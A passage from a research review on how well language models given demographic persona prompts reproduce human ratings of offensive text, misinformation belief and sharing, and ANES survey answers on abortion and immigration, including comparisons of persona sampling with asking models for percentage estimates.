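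Weighting by stakes also has problems. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't think it is enough to feel strongly about an issue, so a high rating alone can't earn a group more weight. Someone has to decide who is affected, which isn't obvious for a claim like the one about Stacey Abrams and inflation. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby start from the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, but argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting votes is open to serious objections.

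These difficulties are a reason to keep the groups' ratings separate for longer instead of using an unexplained average. An organization could check a claim if either the population average or the rating of a clearly affected group is high enough, and publish its reason for checking it. It could then check abortion claims that women find harmful without giving women's ratings extra weight on every topic. But more claims would qualify, so the organization would have to set higher thresholds or check fewer claims that worry everyone moderately.

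The approach depends on having good ratings from the affected group. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (2022) counts participation, credibility, benefits and burdens among the things a fair system has to distribute justly. Giving double weight to the ratings from a model's woman persona doesn't increase women's participation, and if that persona rates abortion claims the same as the man persona does, the extra weight doesn't change the ranking either.

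## Ratings of offensive text and belief in false claims

Researchers have tested persona prompts on larger groups than the 27 workers who rated claim harm, but those groups rated how offensive comments were or said whether they believed false claims and would share them. Naming a gender or race in the prompt changes a model's offensiveness ratings, but often doesn't bring them closer to the named group's. Models given detailed profiles of real people can come close to the overall spread of answers about false claims, but they predict individual answers poorly.

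Judging whether a text is offensive or whether a claim is true is different from rating harm. An insult can be offensive without harming one group more than another, and a politely worded false claim about abortion can still do harm. These studies are therefore better evidence about how persona prompts work than about how large the gender gap in harm ratings should be.

### Naming a group in the prompt

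In the POPQUORN dataset, a demographically representative sample of Americans rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness and 3,718 emails for politeness, both on five-point scales. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) used the dataset to test nine models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*. An earlier version of the study, *Aligning with Whom?*, covered four models.

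The models first predicted how "a person" would rate each text, and then how a man, a woman, or a White, Black or Asian person would. The error is the distance between the model's rating and the group's mean. If women rate a comment 2.4 on average and the model answers 3, the error is 0.6. This table counts the models whose error changed significantly when the prompt named the group:

| Group named | Offensiveness: closer | Offensiveness: further away | Politeness: closer | Politeness: further away |
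|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Woman | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| White | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Black | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Asian | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Naming women reduced four models' error on offensiveness and increased it for four others. The changes ranged from a 0.27-point decrease (Tulu2-13B) to a 0.10-point increase (Mistral 7B), and GPT-4's error did not change significantly. On politeness, naming a group increased error overall.

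A smaller error when the prompt names a group doesn't show that the model has learned how that group rates comments. Women gave the comments an average rating of 1.89 and men 1.88, so naming either gender should hardly change an accurate model's ratings. But Tulu2-13B's error fell by 0.18 points for men and 0.27 for women. Naming a gender probably corrected a general mistake, such as rating everything too high.

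*LLM-as-a-Demographic* provides more direct evidence for this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's offensiveness ratings were only 0.003 above the average of all raters, but the woman persona raised post-trained models' ratings by 0.039. The man persona lowered them by 0.004. The gap between the two personas equals about 0.17 points on the five-point scale, while the gap between women and men was close to zero. Black raters did differ from the average, by 0.052, but the Black persona raised the models' ratings by more, 0.080. The models' politeness ratings were too low without a persona, so personas that raised them tended to reduce the error whether or not the named group differed from other raters.

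A gap of 0.17 points is about as small as the gender gaps in several newer models' harm ratings. It counts as exaggeration here because women and men agree about offensiveness, but on claims about immigration it would count as erosion, because the women and men in the harm dataset disagreed much more. A model could make both errors by adding a small amount to its rating whenever it is prompted to answer as a woman.

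In one Reddit comment related to abortion, the writer hopes that certain laws will be struck down and that men will stop telling women what they can do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, and both groups averaged 2.5 out of 5. Llama 70B's answer probabilities imply an average rating of about 2.5 when it answered as a man but only 1.2 when it answered as a woman. The model may have predicted that women would agree with the comment and therefore not be offended. Eight raters are too few to establish that men and women find the comment equally offensive, but the example shows how a model given a persona can base its offensiveness rating on a guess about that person's politics.

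Refusals make some of these comparisons unreliable. In the offensiveness ratings, GPT-3.5 gave no valid answer for 1.3 percent of comments when asked about "a person", 4 percent for a man, 17 percent for a woman and 71 percent for a Black person. Its error for Black raters fell by 0.18 points, but only on the 29 percent of comments it rated. GPT-4 always gave a valid answer. The harm experiments used prompts designed to avoid refusals, so refusals probably affected them less.

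### Whose ratings models match when no group is named

GPT-3.5's neutral harm ratings of abortion claims were closer to men's ratings than to women's. The offensiveness studies don't show a general tendency like this. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between the errors for women and men in eight of the nine models when rating offensiveness, and five models were significantly closer to women when rating politeness. The abortion result is therefore more likely to reflect something about the topic or the raters than a male point of view that GPT-3.5 applies to every text. This evidence is weak, though, because women and men rated the texts similarly.

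Race makes a more consistent difference. When the prompt named no group, six of the nine models had significantly larger errors for Black raters than for White raters on offensiveness, and all nine did on politeness. GPT-4's error on offensiveness was 0.22 points larger for Black raters.

Part of this difference is noise, because each comment had about seven White raters, while comments with any Black raters had fewer than two of them on average. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* checked for this by comparing groups with similar numbers of raters. The differences shrank, but post-trained models still matched White raters best.

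*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 219,000 human ratings from five datasets of offensive or hateful text. The only difference between groups that appeared in all five datasets was that the models' ratings correlated less strongly with Black raters' than with White raters'. The models' ratings correlated better with women's in four datasets and with men's in the fifth.

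The harm dataset has too few ratings from Black workers to show whether models have the same problem with claims about Black Americans.

Alipour and colleagues also tried to predict when a model would give exactly the same rating as a person. The person's gender and race, together with the dataset, explained almost nothing, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015 (0 means the predictors don't help). Adding the difficulty of the text, the person's sensitivity to offensive language, the rating itself and agreement within the person's group raised the pseudo-R² to 0.213. This doesn't prove that sensitivity matters more than demographics, because the researchers calculated several of the added measures from the same rating that the model had to match. But the demographic differences were small even without those measures. For example, the model matched women's ratings about half a percentage point less often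 than men's.

### What demographics add to knowing the rater

A persona prompt names a group but gives no examples of how its members answer. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether training could teach a model the connection. They combined five datasets, including POPQUORN, with a total of 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. The ratings covered offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B to predict the rating that a particular person gave a particular text, using one of four inputs:

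- the text alone
- the text and the person's age, gender, race and education
- the text and an ID number for the person
- the text, the ID number and the four characteristics

They scored the predictions with macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, and averaged the scores over 30 training runs.

In the first test, the texts were new but the model had seen other ratings by the same people. The four characteristics (gender, race, age and education) improved its predictions on all five tasks, but the person's ID number improved them much more. Adding the characteristics to the ID number made no substantial difference.

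The second test used people whose ratings were not in the training data. On offensiveness, for example, the model trained on ratings from 183 people and predicted those of 53 others. Adding the raters' characteristics to the text now improved predictions only negligibly.

The characteristics helped in the first test because they often identified a single person. The offensiveness raters included 17 White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one Black man in his sixties with a college degree. If he usually gave high ratings, the model could learn to predict high ratings for his profile without learning anything about Black men in general. The results fit this explanation, since predictions improved most for people with a unique profile and did not consistently improve for people with the most common ones.

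This casts doubt on fine-tuning, the most successful method in the harm experiments. Those experiments tested the fine-tuned model on new claims but with the same raters, as in the first test by Orlikowski and colleagues. Because the dataset included so few women, the model could have learned the habits of a handful of people. Having new women and men rate the test claims would show whether the model still matches the gender gaps in human ratings.

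This comparison has limits. Neumann and colleagues trained on group means, which average out some individual habits. A model also can't learn a group difference that barely exists, and women and men hardly differ on offensiveness, though they may differ more on harm. Suppose half the raters are women, and ratings of abortion claims have a standard deviation of 1.7 points within each gender. If the gender gap is 1.77 points, as it was among the workers, gender explains about 21 percent of the variation in ratings. If the gap is 0.4 points, as national polls might suggest, gender explains just over 1 percent. In that case, even a perfect woman persona would reveal very little about what any particular woman thinks.

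### When a model can replace a few raters

Models predict a group's average answer more easily and accurately than one person's answer. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a target group would find each of 120 online comments toxic. At least 50 members of the group had judged each comment as toxic or not. For women, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

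That is useful when the alternative is one or two raters, but it is not very accurate. If a comment divides women evenly, the average of four answers is typically off by 25 percentage points. In recent national polls on abortion, women and men differ by only 9 to 17 points. Errors that affect the estimates for both genders equally would cancel out in the gap, but other errors would not. Human estimators predicted the differences between men and non-binary people significantly better than most of the models did. Amin and colleagues warn against extending their results to more contested subjects without new tests.

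They also found that turning on a model's reasoning mode could make its estimates worse. The model tended to shift from estimating what the group would say to applying its own definition of toxicity. Something similar could explain why GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, showed almost no gender gap on abortion claims. Reading its reasoning on those claims, where available, would help test this.

### Believing a false claim and sharing it

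Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave models much more information than a gender. They used three surveys that asked people whether they believed certain false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and whether they would share them. Each model received a respondent's profile, which covered demographics, attitudes and habits such as political leaning and media use, and the people the respondent discussed things with. The model then judged the same claims that the respondent had judged.

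The researchers tested 13 configurations of models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and averaged their answers for most of the analysis. The results for the original prompt were:

| | Public health, US (2023) | Climate change, US (2025) | Pandemic politics, South Korea (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 486 | 377 | 708 |
| False claims | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Correlation between simulated and real belief | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
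| Correlation between simulated and real sharing | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Correlation between belief and sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between belief and sharing, models | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Share of variation in belief explained by profile, people | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Share of variation in belief explained by profile, models | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The models matched the distribution of human answers better than they matched individual answers. GPT-5.1's Wasserstein distance from the human answers was between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, although some other configurations did much worse. Matching a distribution is easier because it doesn't require predicting who gave which answer. Randomly shuffling the answers among respondents would leave the distribution unchanged. The models predicted individual belief better than such a shuffle would, but their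 correlation with real sharing in the South Korean survey was practically zero.

The models also treated believing a claim and sharing it as almost the same thing. In the climate survey, however, 59 percent of people agreed with a claim that the Paris climate treaty hurts the United States while letting China and India pollute more, but only 24 percent said they were likely to share it. People may keep some beliefs to themselves, and they may share a claim they doubt because it is entertaining.

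This matters for claim prioritization because the scheme that Neumann and colleagues draw on treats believability and likelihood of spread as separate dimensions. A model that can't distinguish them would in effect count one dimension twice and would tend to miss claims that few people believe but many share.

The profiles predicted the models' answers far better than they predicted people's. Averaging 13 configurations explains less than half of this excess, by removing random variation that a single person's answers still contain. On climate beliefs, the configurations had an average correlation of 0.25 with people's answers, and pooling them raised it only to 0.29. If they had contained a lot of random variation, pooling would have helped more. A rough correction based on those two correlations lowers the share of variation that the profiles explain from 0.76 to about 0.56, still more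 than five times the human figure. Chen and colleagues found a similar excess in individual models, whose answers on gender roles depended too heavily on political views.

The models made little use of the profile's information about the respondent's personal network. Leaving it out substantially weakened predictions of belief and sharing in the human data but made little or no difference in the simulated data. Moving it to the end of the prompt did not change this. Choi and colleagues found that the models' reasoning mentioned political leaning and trust in science much more often than personal contacts, and that the same attitudes often appeared alongside misinformation in an open training dataset. They treat this only as a possible explanation. The size of the network effect in people is also uncertain, because the full profile explained so little of their answers.

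If models judge harm this way, they could underestimate the harm of rumors that spread within a small community, which ranking by popularity already misses. But the harm question is about what a claim would do to other people, not whether the respondent believes it, and none of the 13 claims in these surveys was about abortion, immigration or LGBTQ people. The harm prompts also included no political views for the models to rely on too heavily.

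The harm dataset allows a more direct test of whether models link harm to falsehood more closely than people do. Researchers could ask the models the other questions that its human raters answered, such as how false each claim appeared.

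## Abortion and immigration questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies

The harm ratings came from only 27 workers, so a difference between their ratings and a model's could reflect a problem with either the model or the sample. The 2020 ANES provides a much larger human benchmark for policy questions on the same topics. It interviewed 8,280 American citizens before the election, nearly all of them online (DeBell, Amsbary and colleagues, 2022, *Methodology Report for the ANES 2020 Time Series Study*). In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu put two of the survey's questions to GPT-4 and to the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

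On abortion, GPT-4 favored leaving the decision to the woman until the prompt included the respondent's religion, and then favored allowing abortion only in extreme cases. On immigration, GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models gave the same answer for almost every kind of American.

### The questions and the 395 profiles

Both questions ask people to choose the position closest to their own. The table paraphrases the options and gives the share of people who chose each one, leaving out those who did not answer:

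| Option | Abortion | People | Unauthorized immigrants | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never permitted | 9.7% | Make them felons and send them back | 12.4% |
| 2 | Only for rape, incest or danger to the woman's life | 22.7% | Let them stay for a limited time as guest workers | 14.9% |
| 3 | For other reasons too, but only once the need is clearly established | 13.8% | Let them stay and qualify for citizenship if they meet conditions such as paying back taxes and learning English | 55.1% |
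| 4 | Always available as a personal choice | 50.1% | Let them stay and qualify for citizenship without penalties | 17.6% |
| 5 | Other | 3.6% | | |

These unweighted shares come from the 6,475 respondents whom Li and colleagues used. DeBell and colleagues warn that the survey needs its weights to represent the population, so the shares are approximate. Almost half of the respondents had a bachelor's degree, and fewer than 6 percent were Black. Li and colleagues also left out everyone who described their religion as "something else".

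The researchers grouped the remaining respondents by sex, race, education and religion, and found 395 combinations in the data. Each combination became a profile, such as a Hispanic Catholic man with a graduate degree. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a US citizen with these characteristics, that the year was 2020, and that it was answering a survey.

The researchers read the models' probabilities directly, so they did not need to ask each question many times. This also avoids the distortion that a low temperature can cause. For GPT-4, they used the probability it returned for each option number. For the Llama models, they wrote out a reply for each option, such as "The answer would be 1", measured the probability of each reply, and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

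### Adding up the subgroups

Structural consistency means that a model's estimates for small groups, weighted by population share and added up, equal its estimate for the larger group they make up. If 70 percent of women are religious, and a model estimates that 20 percent of religious women and 90 percent of other women would choose option 4 on abortion, its estimate for all women should be 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 90, or 41 percent. If its direct estimate for all women is 80 percent, at least one of the three estimates is wrong.

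The between-the-groups test for harm ratings would miss this error, because 80 is between 20 and 90. Structural consistency is a stricter test because it uses the survey's weights. Real survey data always pass it, since every total comes from the same individual answers.

Li and colleagues asked each question with no profile, then with sex, then with sex and race, and so on up to all four characteristics. On abortion, GPT-4 and Llama 405B most often chose option 4 until the prompt included religion, and then most often chose option 2. Llama 70B was somewhat more consistent, and Llama 8B gave more varied answers that also changed as the profile grew.

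The researchers measured the size of the inconsistency using accuracy, which they define as the chance that an answer drawn from the model matches one drawn from a person in the same group. For women, GPT-4's accuracy on abortion was about 0.5 when the prompt gave only the person's sex, and about 0.35 when the researchers combined its answers for the detailed profiles.

The accuracy figures give a rough idea of the distributions behind them. A model that always chose option 4 would score 0.50, because half of the people chose it. A model that gave option 2 to every Protestant and Catholic, who make up 57 percent of the sample, and option 4 to everyone else would score 0.35:

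| | People | Option 4 for everyone | Option 2 for Protestants and Catholics, option 4 for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 9.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 22.7% | 0 | 57% |
| Option 3 | 13.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Option 4 | 50.1% | 100% | 43% |
| Option 5 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Total variation distance from people | 0 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

GPT-4 may not have followed either rule exactly, and women's answers differ a little from the whole sample's. But if these estimates are close, adding race, education and religion to the prompt cut GPT-4's share for option 4 by more than half. Religion matters to people's views on abortion, but much less uniformly than this drop suggests. Mitchell reports that in Pew's 2026 survey, most Catholics and 63 percent of White non-evangelical Protestants wanted abortion legal in all or most cases.

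The table also shows that accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model represents the public. Answers that matched the public's distribution exactly would score only 0.33, less than either crude rule. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 0.5 to 0.35 with the detailed profiles, even though in this reconstruction they brought its distribution of answers closer to the public's. But the profiles got the most common answer wrong, so anyone who relied on the combined profiles would conclude that most Americans want abortion banned outside extreme cases.

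Li and colleagues suggest using the inconsistency to get more varied answers, a method they call synthetic variation. A researcher would ask about every kind of man, rather than men in general, and combine the answers by population weight. This produces more than one answer, but the result depends on which characteristics the researcher chooses, and the variety comes from differences between profiles. The combined answers could still leave out the 23 percent of people who chose option 1 or option 3.

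### How minority positions disappear

Li and colleagues use the term homogenization for answers that vary too little within a group. They measure it with the variation ratio, the share of a group that does not give the group's most common answer. If 70 percent of a group choose option 4, the ratio is 0.3. A ratio below 0.05 means that more than 95 percent give the same answer.

In the next table, "near-unanimous" profiles are those with a ratio below 0.05. The accuracy figures compare each profile with the people who fit it, then average the results using the survey's weights. Giving option 4 specifically to atheists therefore raises a model's score, which is why GPT-4 scores higher than the 0.35 it got when the researchers combined its answers first.

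| | Abortion: near-unanimous profiles | Abortion: accuracy | Immigration: near-unanimous profiles | Immigration: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 0.44 | 30% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 0.49 | Nearly all | 0.55 |
| Llama 405B | 80% | 0.47 | Nearly all | 0.55 |
| Llama 70B | 40% | 0.48 | Nearly all | 0.55 |
| Llama 8B | 30% | 0.44 | Fewer | 0.55 |
| Always each profile's most common answer | 100% | 0.56 | 100% | 0.59 |

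On abortion, Llama 70B and Llama 8B appear to be about as varied as people, but the human figure of 40 percent is too high. The profiles average 16 people each, and many have far fewer. A profile with one person is always unanimous, and in any profile with 20 people or fewer, one dissenter keeps the ratio at 0.05 or above.

When the human data is scored against itself, accuracy is 0.44 if larger groups count for more and 0.70 if all profiles count equally, which shows that profiles with very few people are common. If the survey had interviewed hundreds of people for each profile, far fewer than 40 percent of the profiles would probably be near-unanimous. The models' probabilities don't depend on how many people fit a profile, so Llama 70B is probably too uniform as well, and GPT-4 is further from people than the gap between 80 and 40 percent suggests.

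Homogenization was even stronger on immigration. All four models had an accuracy of 0.55, which is also the share of people who chose option 3, citizenship with conditions. The simplest explanation is that the models chose option 3 for almost everyone. This would also explain why the immigration answers looked more structurally consistent than the abortion answers. If a model gives the same answer for every subgroup, the answers will always add up correctly, even if they represent the subgroups badly.

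These profiles would give an editor little indication that 12 percent of people wanted to make unauthorized immigrants felons, or that 18 percent wanted to give them citizenship without penalties.

### Whether models choose the most probable answer

Li and colleagues propose that homogenization results from optimizing for accuracy. If a share pᵢ of a group holds answer i, and a model gives that answer with probability qᵢ, the model's chance of matching a random member is the sum of pᵢ × qᵢ. This sum can't exceed p₁, the share holding the most common answer, and it equals p₁ when the model always gives that answer. For a group split 60 to 40, a model that always gives the majority answer matches 60 percent of the time, while one that reproduces the split matches 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

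The proof is correct, but it doesn't describe how language models learn to predict text, and Li and colleagues locate the cause in that training. The training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. In the group split 60 to 40, the average penalty is about 0.67 for a model that reproduces the split, 1.23 for one that puts 95 percent on the majority view, and infinite for one that puts everything on it. Predicting text therefore rewards a model for keeping minority answers in proportion to how often they appear.

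If the proof doesn't apply to this stage, the cause may lie in the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed Llama 3.1 70B through such training, using 10,000 answers from the World Values Survey. The base model's answers had 1.22 times the standard deviation of people's. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, this ratio fell by about half, to 0.59, while accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. The change of prompt format between the two models may explain part of the drop.

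The results of training on survey answers fit the hypothesis better. When Ziaei trained a later version of the model on these answers, its accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 percent and the spread of its answers fell from 64 to 50 percent of the human spread. Raising the temperature to 1 restored almost none of the spread, so the narrowing was in the model's probabilities and not just in how it picked an answer.

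*Emulate or Estimate?* also points to post-training. It compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from Pew, with each model answering as individual respondents. The base models' answers were closer to people's in every comparison. Differences between groups were about 70 percent as large as the human ones in the base models' answers, and roughly twice as large in the post-trained models' answers. GPT-4's abortion answers look like an extreme case of the post-trained pattern, with too little disagreement among people of the same religion and too much between religions.

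The hypothesis could still be true in a weaker form, in which the model gives whichever answer it believes is most common, even if it is mistaken. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, provide a test. They had three models answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of a country, and separately asked what percentage of that country would give each answer. The answer a model gave in character differed from the one it had called most common on 37 percent of the questions. Whatever makes the models so uniform, they were often not choosing the majority view as they themselves described it. (Asking for percentages is also a possible remedy.)

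The abortion results from Li and colleagues don't show a clear trade-off either. GPT-4 gave near-unanimous answers for twice as many profiles as Llama 70B, but its accuracy was only 0.01 higher. Llama 405B's answers were as uniform as GPT-4's and slightly less accurate than Llama 70B's. All four models tended to settle on one answer for each profile, but always choosing option 4, regardless of profile, would have been at least as accurate as any of them, at about 0.50.

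Any method that predicts each person's most likely answer will normally understate how much answers vary. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, compared three newer models with an ordinary statistical model that used the same six characteristics of 340 people. On whether vaccines are safe, the statistical model's predictions had 71 percent of the variance of people's answers, compared with 26 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 164 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude predicted that 34 percent of people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4 percent did, and its errors were largest for Republicans. A model can therefore exaggerate the differences between groups enough to make the whole population look more divided than it is.

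Huang and Lee also found that rewording the prompt could improve a model's agreement with individuals while making its overall distribution of answers worse. This happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on confidence in federal oversight of vaccines.

### Chinese and US models by party, sex and race

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, gave models more detailed profiles of 2,457 people from the same ANES survey. Besides sex, race, education and religion, the profiles included age, income, ideology and party. The study compared two Chinese developers' models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, with two American ones, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. (It also tried DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which gave no valid answer to the abortion question 99.6 percent of the time.)

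The researchers shortened the abortion question to three answers: never permitted, permitted conditionally, or always permitted. Each model gave one answer per person, and accuracy is the share of people whose own answer it matched:

| Group | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 65% | 33% | 22% | 59% |
| Independents | 53% | 37% | 35% | 45% |
| Republicans | 40% | 53% | 60% | 33% |
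| Liberals | 73% | 31% | 20% | 65% |
| Moderates | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Conservatives | 42% | 54% | 60% | 33% |
| Women | 55% | 42% | 41% | 45% |
| Men | 51% | 39% | 36% | 48% |
| White | 53% | 42% | 40% | 47% |
| Black | 54% | 24% | 23% | 39% |

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 were more accurate for Democrats, while Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o were more accurate for Republicans, so each pair included one Chinese and one American model. Accuracy for men and women differed by at most 6 points for any model, compared with a 38-point difference between the parties for GPT-4o.

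GPT-4o may have reached 60 percent accuracy for Republicans just by giving nearly everyone the same answer. If a model answers "permitted conditionally" for everyone, its accuracy in each group equals the share of that group with that view, which is higher among Republicans than among Democrats. GPT-4o's results look much like this, and Qi and colleagues found that it portrayed Democrats as less liberal on abortion than they were. Stronger evidence comes from moderates, for whom Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 all had an accuracy of 35.60 percent. That would be unlikely unless they gave nearly all moderates the same answer.

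The same tendency could explain why GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 did so badly for Black respondents. Most Black Americans favor legal abortion, so a model that gives everyone the conditional answer will often get their answers wrong.

DeepSeek-V3 was the most accurate overall, at 53 percent, and none of the other three models exceeded 46 percent. In the larger sample that Li and colleagues used, half of the people chose "always permitted." If that was also true of these 2,457 people, giving that answer for everyone would have been more accurate than three of the four models and nearly as accurate as DeepSeek-V3. Knowing a person's party and ideology should have helped the models a lot on this question, but it helped them little.

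GPT-4 moved toward allowing abortion only in extreme cases when the profile included religion. GPT-4o, whose profiles always included religion, also leaned toward allowing it only under certain conditions. The two studies' accuracy figures aren't comparable, because Qi and colleagues merged the survey's two middle positions and counted exact matches.

There is less to compare on immigration, because Qi and colleagues broke down only the US abortion results by group. On their question about returning unauthorized immigrants to their native countries, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as the other models. In the study by Li and colleagues, a model that predicted option 3 for almost everyone would be right about any subgroup only as often as its members chose that option. It would do worst for groups in which many people wanted deportation or citizenship without penalties.

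### How much opinion has changed since 2020

The survey took place almost two years before *Dobbs*, but the models' training data is more recent. Li and colleagues report a December 2023 cutoff for all four of their models. They told the models that it was 2020, while Qi and colleagues gave no year. Some of the mismatch on abortion could therefore come from models describing public opinion from after the survey.

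Opinion on abortion changed little by Pew's measure. According to Mitchell, 60 percent of adults wanted abortion legal in all or most cases in 2020, 63 percent in 2024 and 60 percent in 2026. But this measure combines "all" with "most", so it would not show people moving from one to the other. Elder, Lizotte and Greene, three political scientists writing in Columbia Gorge News (2026), argue that such a shift did happen, with more Americans now opposing any government regulation of abortion. AP-NORC's *Support for legal abortion remains strong* suggests that the shift may have partly reversed. Support for allowing abortion for any reason fell from 61 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in the next poll, close to its 2021 level.

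Even a lasting shift in opinion would not explain the largest errors, because it would have moved people toward option 4, while GPT-4 and Llama 405B moved toward option 2 when the prompt included religion. Americans also did not become nearly unanimous within each demographic group. A shift could more plausibly explain why a model made Republicans slightly too liberal, but a shift of a few points can't account for DeepSeek-V3 being wrong about 60 percent of Republicans.

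The ANES has asked its abortion question in nearly the same words for many years, as the data page *Abortion* documents, so researchers could compare the same model answers with surveys from before and after 2022. If a model told that the year was 2020 still fit the later answers clearly better, its training data would be overriding the date in the prompt.

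## Asking for percentages instead of playing a respondent

A model that gives the same answer for nearly everyone in a group may still contain information about how the group divides. Researchers can try to extract it by asking the model what percentage of the group would choose each answer, instead of asking it to play a member. On policy questions, these estimates usually match real surveys better than simulated respondents do. There is much less evidence that they estimate the gap between women and men accurately, and some of their accuracy may come from poll results in the training data.

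### One abortion question, asked two ways

The ANES abortion question has four main options, from never permitted (1) to always available as a personal choice (4). Among people who chose one of the four, the shares were about 10, 24, 14 and 52 percent. Persona sampling might mean asking the model 20 times to answer as one American adult and counting the answers. A distribution estimate takes one request for all four percentages.

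The table compares the survey with two invented sets of model answers and with a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 24% | 14% | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| Persona sampling, same answer 20 times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Distribution estimate | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
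| Uniform guess | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.27 | 0.58 |

The simulated respondents all give the most common answer, but the resulting distribution is further from the public's than a guess that requires no knowledge. Persona sampling could still be more accurate than asking for percentages when a group is nearly unanimous. If 97 percent of a group chose option 4, persona sampling would miss by 0.03, while an estimate that put 85 percent on option 4 would miss by at least 0.12.

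The two methods differ both in whom the model answers for and in the form of the answer. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, separated these by having simulated people either tick options or state how likely they were to tick each one. Across nine comparisons on questions about media use, life events and important national issues, the ticked answers missed the real percentages by 12.4 points on average. Direct estimates with no simulated people missed by 6.3 points. Simulated people who stated probabilities missed by 5.3, after a correction on one survey that allowed only two choices. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from asking for numbers, not from dropping the personas. (Doudkin discloses a commercial interest in synthetic survey panels, though the results count against the usual way of validating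 them.)

### GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two methods on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided people into 20 groups by ideology (five levels), gender (men and women) and race (white and non-white), which made 1,680 combinations of question and group. For persona sampling, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 20 times how a random member of the group, such as a conservative white woman, would answer, with a one-sentence reason before each answer. For the estimate, they asked once what proportion of the group would choose each answer, again with a reason.

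The estimate had a smaller Wasserstein distance from the human answers than persona sampling did in 1,299 of the 1,680 cases (77.3 percent), and its mean was closer in 72.7 percent. Persona sampling often returned the same answer all 20 times, much like the near-unanimous profiles in the ANES study. Compared with the standard deviation of people's answers, persona sampling's was 0.42 lower on average and the estimate's was 0.04 higher. Persona sampling sometimes did better when the people in a group nearly all agreed.

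With only 20 answers, even a perfect simulation of an evenly split group would miss the true share on a yes-or-no question by about 9 percentage points on average, so the comparison puts persona sampling at some disadvantage. But in many cases all 20 answers were the same, whereas random error would have made them vary. Gong and colleagues did not test different temperatures.

The advantage of asking for percentages may be smaller for newer models. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses a model's accuracy as a number of survey respondents. A model is worth 20 respondents if its mean squared error equals that of a random sample of 20 people. On 961 older survey questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23 respondents when it estimated percentages and 22 when it answered as a panel of 16 personas. The difference was larger for GPT-6.1 Sol (20 and 16),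 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B did very slightly better as a panel. One estimate still takes much less computation than 16 or 20 separate answers.

Gong and colleagues also used a regression to find out where GPT-4o-mini's estimates were least accurate. Compared with moderates, the error in the mean answer was 0.065 higher for very conservative groups and 0.046 higher for conservative ones. For very liberal and liberal groups it was only 0.013 and 0.008 higher. The average error was 0.147, so the difference for conservatives is substantial. Errors for women and men were about equal on every measure. (These figures are best read relative to one another. The study gives an average Wasserstein distance of 0.090, and on a common scale that distance could not be smaller than the average difference in means.)

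With some extra terms, the regression explained 53 percent of the variation in Wasserstein distance on questions that were not used to fit it. A pollster could therefore guess in advance which estimates to distrust, at least for this model and this survey. The same approach failed for persona sampling, where it predicted errors less accurately than a simple average would.

### The indirect evidence on abortion

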